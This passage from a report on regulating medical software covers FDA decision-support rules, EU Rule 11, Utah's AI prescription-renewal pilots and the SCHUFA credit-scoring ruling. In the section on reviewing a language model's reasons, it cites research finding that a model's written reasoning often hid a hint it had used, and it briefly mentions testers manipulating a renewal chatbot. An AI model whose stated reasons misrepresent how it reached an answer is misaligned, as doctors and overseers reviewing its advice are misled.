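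None of these changes benefited software for patients. A program that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, even if unregulated software could give a doctor the same advice. The difference is reasonable, since most patients lack the training to check a recommendation against a treatment guideline. In practice, under other policies, the FDA leaves alone some patient software, such as programs that help people manage an illness without suggesting specific treatments. Covington found no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers.

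### Five functions compared

The table applies the criteria to five functions. The FDA's own examples settle all of them except the language-model summary.

| Function | Device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Drug-interaction alert.* Warns a doctor that a new prescription clashes with a drug the patient already takes | No | It compares the patient's drug list with approved labelling, and the doctor can open the source |
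| *Image reader.* Marks a suspicious spot on a chest scan and rates its severity | Yes | It analyses an image and gives a specific diagnostic output |
| *Sepsis alarm.* Searches the record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff | Yes | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision, which leaves little time for review |
| *Insulin calculator.* Tells a patient with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal | Yes | It advises a patient, who must act on the result quickly |
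| *Language-model summary.* Condenses a patient's record for a doctor and proposes a diagnosis | It depends | The answer turns on what it reads, how urgent the case is and whether the doctor can check its basis |

Two examples in the 2026 guidance closely resemble the language-model summary. In one, software summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. In the other, software uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to propose a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. A health professional reviews, revises and finalises both outputs, and the FDA extends enforcement discretion to both.

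The agency would probably treat a language-model summary the same way if it relied on written records and accepted medical sources, and if the doctor could check its basis. The software would become a device if the developer also designed it to interpret the scan. Many current language models accept images as well as text, so a developer could turn a summary tool into a device by adding an upload button for X-rays.

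### Why advice can still be a device

None of the five functions does anything to a patient by itself, yet at least three are devices. The clearest case in the guidance is a program that analyses an abnormality in an image and gives the doctor a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. The doctor decides which is right. The FDA objects only to the program's input, an image rather than medical information. If a radiologist described the abnormality in words and a program produced the same list from her report, that program would meet both criteria that the image program fails.

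So a developer cannot avoid regulation merely by promising that a doctor makes the final decision. The FDA explains its treatment of images partly by noting that it has regulated such software for many years. There is also a practical case, because a misread scan, like a misheard drug name, can distort later recommendations once the error is in the patient's record.

But the kind of input is only a rough guide to how well a doctor can check the advice. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan within seconds, whereas checking a ranking of cancer drugs against a dozen clinical studies could take an afternoon.

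Software can also act without being a device. Congress excluded programs for the administrative support of health care facilities, so a scheduling system can send appointment reminders without anyone approving each one. A system that issues prescriptions itself could not rely on the decision-support exclusion, which covers only recommendations to a professional.

### International categories and the European rule

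Regulators elsewhere have tried to grade medical software by how directly its output leads to treatment. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from the United States, the European Union, Japan and other countries cooperate, published the best-known scheme in 2014. It distinguishes three uses of a program's output:

- Output that *informs* clinical management offers options or background, and does not trigger immediate or near-term action.
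- Output that *drives* clinical management helps with a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or guides the next test or treatment.
- Output that *treats or diagnoses* leads to immediate or near-term action, for example by controlling a connected pump or detecting a disease.

The IMDRF combines these uses with the seriousness of the patient's condition to produce four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has matched the categories to the classes in European law, which run from I through IIa and IIb to III. The table lists the IMDRF category first and the suggested European class second.

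| Patient's condition | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II / IIa | III / IIb | IV / III |
| Serious | I / IIa | II / IIa | III / IIb |
| Not serious | I / IIa | I / IIa | II / IIa |

The IMDRF's scheme sensibly rates the sepsis alarm above a program that lists treatments for hay fever. It is harder to say when information starts to "drive" a decision. The renewal program informs a doctor who considers its proposal carefully, but it drives treatment in a clinic where doctors accept nearly every proposal. The developer may not know which kind of clinic will buy the program.

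IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 scheme with advice on describing software and its risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2024), working from the draft, reported that the hazards of such software often come from the information it provides, because a wrong output can lead a user to take the wrong action. On that view, software that only gives advice can still cause harm indirectly.

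The FDA's 2019 draft guidance also relied on the difference between informing and driving, but the agency abandoned that approach in 2022, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) describes. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* criticized the draft for drawing overly fine distinctions. It also argued that the 2022 tests contradicted the statute, because software that gives one urgent recommendation is still providing recommendations.

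This argument is strong on the wording of the recommendation criterion but weaker against the exclusion of urgent uses, which also rests on the doctor's ability to review the advice. The 2026 policy largely solves the practical problem of single recommendations, but the FDA has not conceded the legal point.

Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, takes a different approach. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical-device software is in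 Class I.

From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Rule 11 does not exempt advice that a doctor can check, so even software that only informs decisions about minor conditions usually needs this assessment.

EU law treats drug-interaction alerts more strictly than American law does. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it doesn't act on the body. The Court was applying an older directive, but the same reasoning fits the present Regulation. A supplier would therefore need a notified body's certificate to sell such an alert in the EU, although an American hospital can use it as unregulated software.

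Under the European rule, regulators do not have to judge whether a doctor can review the software's reasons. But the rule also covers many simple tools, and it hardly distinguishes advice that informs a decision from advice that drives it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the Regulation, including Rule 11.

### Can a doctor review a language model's reasons?

Critics of the American approach can argue that no language model meets the independent-review criterion. A model computes its answer from billions of numbers, and nobody can read its reasons from them. Its written explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.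 The model is now old and the questions were not about patients, but a doctor who reads a model's explanation could likewise be checking plausible reasons that did not produce the answer.

One of the FDA's examples supports the critics. In it, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a patient's yearly mammogram. The FDA still calls it a device, partly because doctors cannot tell which information it considered or which variables most influenced its advice. The developer of a language model may be unable to determine this about its own model either.

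The usual reply is that the law requires a review of the *basis* for a recommendation, which need not include the model's internal workings. At the FDA webinar, O'Leary said that even deep neural networks, which include language models, can meet the criteria. Suppose a summary suggests heart failure and cites the patient's breathlessness, swollen ankles and a passage from a guideline, with a link to each. The doctor can open the links and judge whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, much as she would assess a colleague's opinion without knowing how he reached it.

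This reply works for the evidence the summary includes, but not for what it leaves out. The same patient may be taking amlodipine, which can cause swollen ankles. If the summary omits the drug, the doctor may be misled even though all the links are correct. She could find the omission by reading the whole record, but the summary was supposed to save her that work. The FDA recommends that software report missing data, which helps when a test result is absent from the record but not when the model has overlooked a drug that is there.

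Developers could reduce the problem by using the model only to put results into readable prose. Conventional software would produce those results by comparing the patient's drugs, symptoms and test results with a published guideline, so the doctor could check each step of the comparison. Such a system would miss diagnoses that no guideline covers, which are among the cases where a doctor might most want help.

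Supporters of regulation answer that software that fails the independent-review criterion can still reach the market as a device. The developer would then have to show the FDA how well it performs, instead of leaving each doctor to work out whether to trust it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. When a model's reasoning is hard to inspect, tests on many patients are better evidence than the model's own explanation.

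Testing an open-ended model is difficult, though, because doctors can ask it almost anything and developers update it often. The FDA has also said little about how it would proceed. Its 2026 guidance names AI and machine learning among the methods a developer might have to summarise, so Covington slightly overstates when it calls the guidance silent on AI. But none of the guidance's examples mentions a language model, and Covington is right that it remains unclear how the FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians. A developer that cannot show doctors the evidence behind a proposed diagnosis would be wise to assume that it is making a device.

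## Medical software that acts on its own authority

Some medical systems act without a clinician's approval. In the United States, insulin pumps have adjusted their own doses since 2016, and since 2018 software has screened photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor reading them. In October 2025 Utah agreed to let a company's software renew prescriptions, though a physician must approve each one in the first phase.

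### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, and the amount they need changes with food, exercise and sleep. Too much can make a person lose consciousness. In September 2016 the FDA approved the first pump that sets part of the dose itself, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. A later system, Tandem's Control-IQ, works like this:

1. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
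2. The software predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the prediction is in a middle range, the pump delivers the background rate that the patient and her doctor programmed. It delivers more above 160 milligrams per decilitre, less below about 112 and none below 70.
4. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can add a correction dose, at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.
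5. The next reading shows the latest level, and the cycle starts again.

The pump can make 288 of these adjustments a day, so nobody could approve each one. The patient still has to enter meals, because insulin works too slowly to catch up with the rise in blood sugar that follows.

Once the pump has delivered insulin, nobody can take it back. The system is acceptable because each automatic dose is small and the software soon gets a new glucose reading. It also has a safe fallback. If the sensor stops reporting for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the programmed background rate the patient would have received without the automation.

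In a six-month trial of 168 people (Brown et al., 2019), those using Control-IQ increased the share of time their glucose was in the target range from 61% to 71%, while those using a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the Control-IQ group spent about 2.6 more hours a day in range.

### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for this damage. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers her to an eye specialist or calls for another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

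Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software in ten primary care clinics. Among 819 patients with complete results, it missed 25 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and unnecessarily referred 65 of the other 621.

An unnecessary referral is easy to correct because a specialist examines the patient before treating her. A missed case is worse because the patient may not have another eye examination for a year. Regulators could accept this risk because the disease usually progresses slowly, many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination anyway, and the software performs a single task that its maker could test against expert readings. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, may change how it pays for such software. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that retinal screening is among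 21 billing codes that would move to a new category for software services in 2027.

Neither system is a close precedent for renewing prescriptions. A pump gets a new reading within minutes, but renewal software may get no new information about a patient until she returns in 30 to 90 days. It also has to evaluate many different drugs, largely from what she reports.

### How Utah's renewal software works

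Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with two Utah agencies, the Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The legislature had created the AI office in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules temporarily so that companies could test AI products.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite its title. It lets the software authorise renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. Amlodipine, the blood-pressure drug in the earlier examples, is on the list of permitted medicines, and a patient who wants to renew it goes through these steps:

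1. *Notice.* Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.
2. *Identity.* An outside company verifies who she is, which also stops her from opening several accounts to collect extra pills.
3. *Prescription.* She photographs the bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to her identity and reads the drug and dose.
4. *Dispensing record.* The software checks Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
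5. *Clinical questions.* The software asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. *Decision.* It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.
7. *Transmission.* An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy she chose, marked as coming from an AI system. During the first phase, a physician must review it before it goes.

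The software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a doubtful renewal to one. Otherwise, her case reaches a physician only if the software detects a problem. If she forgets to mention a fainting spell and the software doesn't ask the right question, it will handle a difficult case as a routine one.

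The software also has a weaker fallback than an insulin pump. If it cannot identify the patient or read her prescription, it shows her a message that it cannot help and a technical support address, and she may still have no tablets.

### From approval to spot checks

The agreement is an example of graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements relax in stages as performance warrants. It sets out three phases:

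- *Phase one* covers the first 250 patients. A licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before anything goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase two* covers the next 1,000 patients. Physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards.
- *Phase three* covers everyone after that. Physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year. A second language model also checks all the conversations.

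On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, phase one is level 5 because the software needs a person's approval. Phase two is close to level 7 because the software acts and a physician finds out later. Late review is still useful in phase two, since a physician who spots a mistake after two days can telephone the patient and stop the other 88 days of a 90-day supply. But in phase three, the monthly check would miss at least nine out of ten mistaken renewals.

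In January 2026, the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement has no such rule and refers only to the first 250 patients. The state later adopted a similar rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval.

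That change matters because a small sample can miss rare but serious errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Under the original rule, most of those 250 could have been for low-risk drugs such as allergy tablets, and the software would still have gained more freedom with blood thinners.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure before advancing, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. The AI office therefore has to judge whether the results are good enough.

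### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main figures, which the table converts into numbers per 100 requests.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| *Software recommended renewal* | *72* |
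| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | 2 |
| *Software referred the case to a physician* | *28* |
| Physician agreed with the referral | 19 |
| Physician thought the software was too cautious | 9 |

These results explain why reports give different agreement rates. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The rate rises to 97% if every renewal that either physician accepted counts as appropriate. Across all requests, including referrals, physicians agreed with the software's first choice about 85% of the time.

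When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) repeated Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to the company's proposal, that figure came from a separate study of 500 urgent-care video visits, and two of the study's authors were Doctronic's founders. The figure doesn't show how well the software renews prescriptions.

The 91% figure is the most useful of these. The 97% figure is biased upwards because a second physician reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had doubts, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Some of the 66 straightforward approvals might have failed a second review.

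Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, as Fierce Healthcare notes, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss a problem the software never asked about. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, claims that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. That comparison is weak if it relies on the second reviews, because those physicians saw only disputed cases.

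The AI office was in no hurry to make the software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help some of the nine patients in every 100 whom physicians thought the software had referred unnecessarily, but the software might then also approve renewals for some of the 19 it was right to refer.

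About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic used a published rating framework to analyse the cases in which its software and the physicians disagreed, and classed them as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are reassuring about the service as it then operated, but they are weak evidence of what would happen without physicians, who were checking every renewal before it went out. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

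No Doctronic renewal is known to have reached a pharmacy without a physician's prior approval. In April, the state described the pilot as still in phase one, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, said in an interview after the May results that doctors were still "in the loop". *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation first. So TechTarget was describing the plan when it wrote that the system renews prescriptions "autonomously".

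The 12-month agreement reached its end in late October 2026. The office can extend it, but no public decision is known.

### Missing records and manipulation

Surescripts can show the software which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not why a doctor stopped one. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should also have to obtain patients' medical records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. For example, a record might show that a patient's blood pressure is now too low, or that her kidneys have begun to fail.

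The office nevertheless recommended against a strict requirement. It noted that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that many ordinary renewals already involve little review. For instance, a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Under the office's proposal, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and would document why if they declined both.

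The comparison with ordinary practice is fair. The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for three drugs that were on the list. It would require current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The office later removed two other drugs from the list, flecainide (which treats abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets).

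The memorandum also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its current rules prohibit companies in these pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

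Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's service reported potential security weaknesses. The office replied that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the software from dispensing controlled drugs. This is only partly reassuring, because a person trying to deceive the system isn't a typical user. The identity check and the fixed drug list help most if conventional software enforces them, so that nothing a patient types can change them.

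### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

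The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. Officials promised to involve the board more closely, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

The state's reply addresses the current phase but not the board's main worry, which is what happens once physicians stop approving renewals in advance. Carney and Tipton of the American College of Physicians shared that worry in a letter to the board, opposing any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

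The board is right that a good renewal involves clinical judgment, but it compares the software with ideal practice. The state's memorandum describes clinicians who cover for colleagues and work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Software that asks every patient about side effects could do better than a hurried clinician, but agreement between the software and Doctronic's physicians cannot show that it does. The state would have to compare patients' health under software renewal and clinician renewal.

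Doctronic compares its patients with those who get no renewal at all. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the company's founders said that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. But people miss doses for many reasons, and Pavelle himself estimated that obstacles to getting a prescription cause about 30% of the problem. His estimate included patients who cannot afford their drugs, and faster renewals would not help them.

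### Who is the prescriber under federal law?

In *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh raised questions of federal law about the programme. Utah can decide not to enforce its own rules but cannot waive federal ones, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to them.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug". Refills need the prescriber's authorisation too. Utah has promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic's software, but it has not licensed the software. The state's AI office says such agreements do not license companies to practise a regulated profession.

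The state's answer is that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. Standing orders are a precedent for this, since they let nurses vaccinate patients whom the authorising doctor has never met. But a nurse is also licensed and can notice that a patient looks ill.

The named physician may also have less responsibility than the arrangement suggests. In the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the AI office's claim, in its published answers, that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

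An injured patient can still sue, because the agreement preserves her legal remedies. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts have not settled whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the signing doctor. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) also reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI.

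Under federal device law, Doctronic could argue that its software is exempt as clinical decision support while a physician reviews each recommendation and can check its basis. The software loses that exemption once it sends renewals itself, so Utah's approval of phase two could change the software's federal status even if Doctronic changed none of its code.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That leaves the legal questions open, and a later administration could take a different view.

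Congress could settle who may prescribe. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. No committee vote is known, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill is stricter in one respect than Utah's agreement, which does not specifically require FDA authorisation, only any federal permits the project needs.

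### Psychiatric renewals and first prescriptions

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says the software may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If that counts only office hours, the wait could be three working days, which is far too long for someone who is suicidal.

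In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. One, with August AI, is another renewal service. Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, said it incorporated lessons from the earlier renewal pilot. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the changes include outside evaluators, better links to medical records and a formula for judging which drugs are riskier. In another pilot, Expect Fitness will use AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first.

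The third company, Nolla Health, has software that can write first-time prescriptions. A patient photographs her face from five angles and answers questions about her health. The software scores her acne, chooses a treatment and prepares the prescription. It may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and must turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding.

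The table compares the terms of the three prescribing agreements for which the state or news reports give numbers. Doctronic's terms are the ones it originally signed.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start or renew acne treatments |
| Review before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
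| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Legion's software can differ from physicians on at most four of its first 250 requests. Doctronic's 91% match rate with physicians would fail both Legion's standard and Nolla's, although the companies may measure this differently. Oddly, the state set no minimum match rate in the agreement that covers the most drugs, which originally included heart medicines.

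Nolla's software does more of the clinical work than Doctronic's because it also makes the diagnosis, but its mistakes should usually do less damage. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. In the first phase, two physicians must agree to each prescription. But the first 100 patients may include few people the software should turn away, so a perfect record on hard stops would not prove much. The software also analyses images of a patient's skin to choose her treatment, so it is hard to see how it could avoid being a device under the FDA's criteria.

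According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla began offering prescriptions on 5 October. It was the first company to meet the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The American Medical Association still opposes AI practising medicine on its own, and its chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that such systems can meet the standards expected of doctors.

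## Advice that works as a decision

In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician must approve every renewal, so the software is formally advisory. If the physician approved every proposal without reading it, the software would in effect decide each case. A *de facto decision* is a recommendation that determines the outcome in practice, although a person formally decides.

Some legal protections apply only when a machine decides, so a company could escape them by paying an employee to click "confirm". Lawmakers therefore try to cover advice that works as a decision. Some rules depend on how strongly the software's output affects the outcome, while others depend on what the reviewer knows, reads and may change. American device law uses a related test, excluding software only if doctors need not "rely primarily" on it. The leading court case on the subject is about consumer credit.

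### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. In July 2018, a customer applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

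The customer, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

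The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person explicitly consents to. If the score was only a preparatory act, as SCHUFA's account implied, Article 22 could apply to the bank's refusal but not to the score.

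On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected that reading in CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), also known as case C-634/21. It went through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
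3. *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that when a score "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, calculating it is itself an automated decision.

At the second step, the Court asked whether the *score* was automated, not whether anyone at the bank had considered the application. An employee's review of every file therefore doesn't by itself take the score outside Article 22. That review matters under the third condition, as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

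The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank generally could not provide it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also avoid the other safeguards in Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

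This is a convincing reason to make SCHUFA explain itself. The finding about reliance is less secure, since the Court took it from the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Benchmark for creditworthiness*, SCHUFA replied after the ruling that its customers considered the score important but "generally not the only decisive factor". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a bank might weigh income and savings carefully for everyone with a good score and still refuse nearly everyone with a bad one on the score alone.

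The case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had argued that it also looked at income and existing debts. The judges found that it still relied enough on the score, because it requested one for every application, from a model that SCHUFA had built specially for this type of loan. They required the Hesse commissioner to make SCHUFA explain which data had lowered OQ's score, ranked by influence, though SCHUFA could keep its formulas secret. They also allowed an appeal.

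### Proving that the score mattered

German courts disagreed about how much an applicant has to prove, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk that the score had a decisive influence was enough. The regional court in Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presumed that a score determines the decision of a company that pays for it, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. The higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence about the individual refusal, which few applicants can supply because they cannot see the bank's files.

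Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four pro-consumer judgments on 21 October 2026 because the lower court had not established whether Schufa scores had harmed the consumers, Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. However, it also made such harm easier to prove. If a consumer shows that a company refused her a contract shortly after receiving her score, courts now presume that the score was decisive, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*.

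Timing alone is weak evidence, because the bank may have refused her for having no job. The presumption is still fair, since the companies, not the applicant, hold the records that could show this. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, welcomes this part of the ruling but objects that people can inspect the calculation only after it has hurt them. Someone with a wrong entry in her file may find it only after losing a flat. A German law that takes effect on 20 November 2026 should help. Reuters reports that it will require SCHUFA to explain its calculations even to people who have not been refused a contract.

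Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has drawn the same limit. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019 and could have used it to automatically refuse him payment by instalments. A lower court ruled that this possibility was enough. The higher court overturned the judgment because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about him.

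datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed his contract and cancelled it about a minute later because of a score from the agency KSV1870. The data protection authority found that no person had taken part. It barred KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent, but it accepted the supplier's own automated check as necessary for the contract. The exception for contracts protects only a company that is making one with the person, so it did not cover KSV1870, which had only advised the supplier.

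In its *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025, the Court of Justice later clarified what such an agency must explain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth 10 euros a month. The judgment requires an explanation that the person can understand. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) summarises the ruling as a duty to give details of "the data and formulas", but a complex formula by itself would not meet that standard.

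The Court has not settled how serious the effect must be. Austria's Supreme Court has asked the Court whether Article 22 covers an online shop's automatic refusal to offer certain payment options, according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025). A customer who is refused payment in instalments can still buy the item if she can pay the full price at once.

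### A tool that advises job centres

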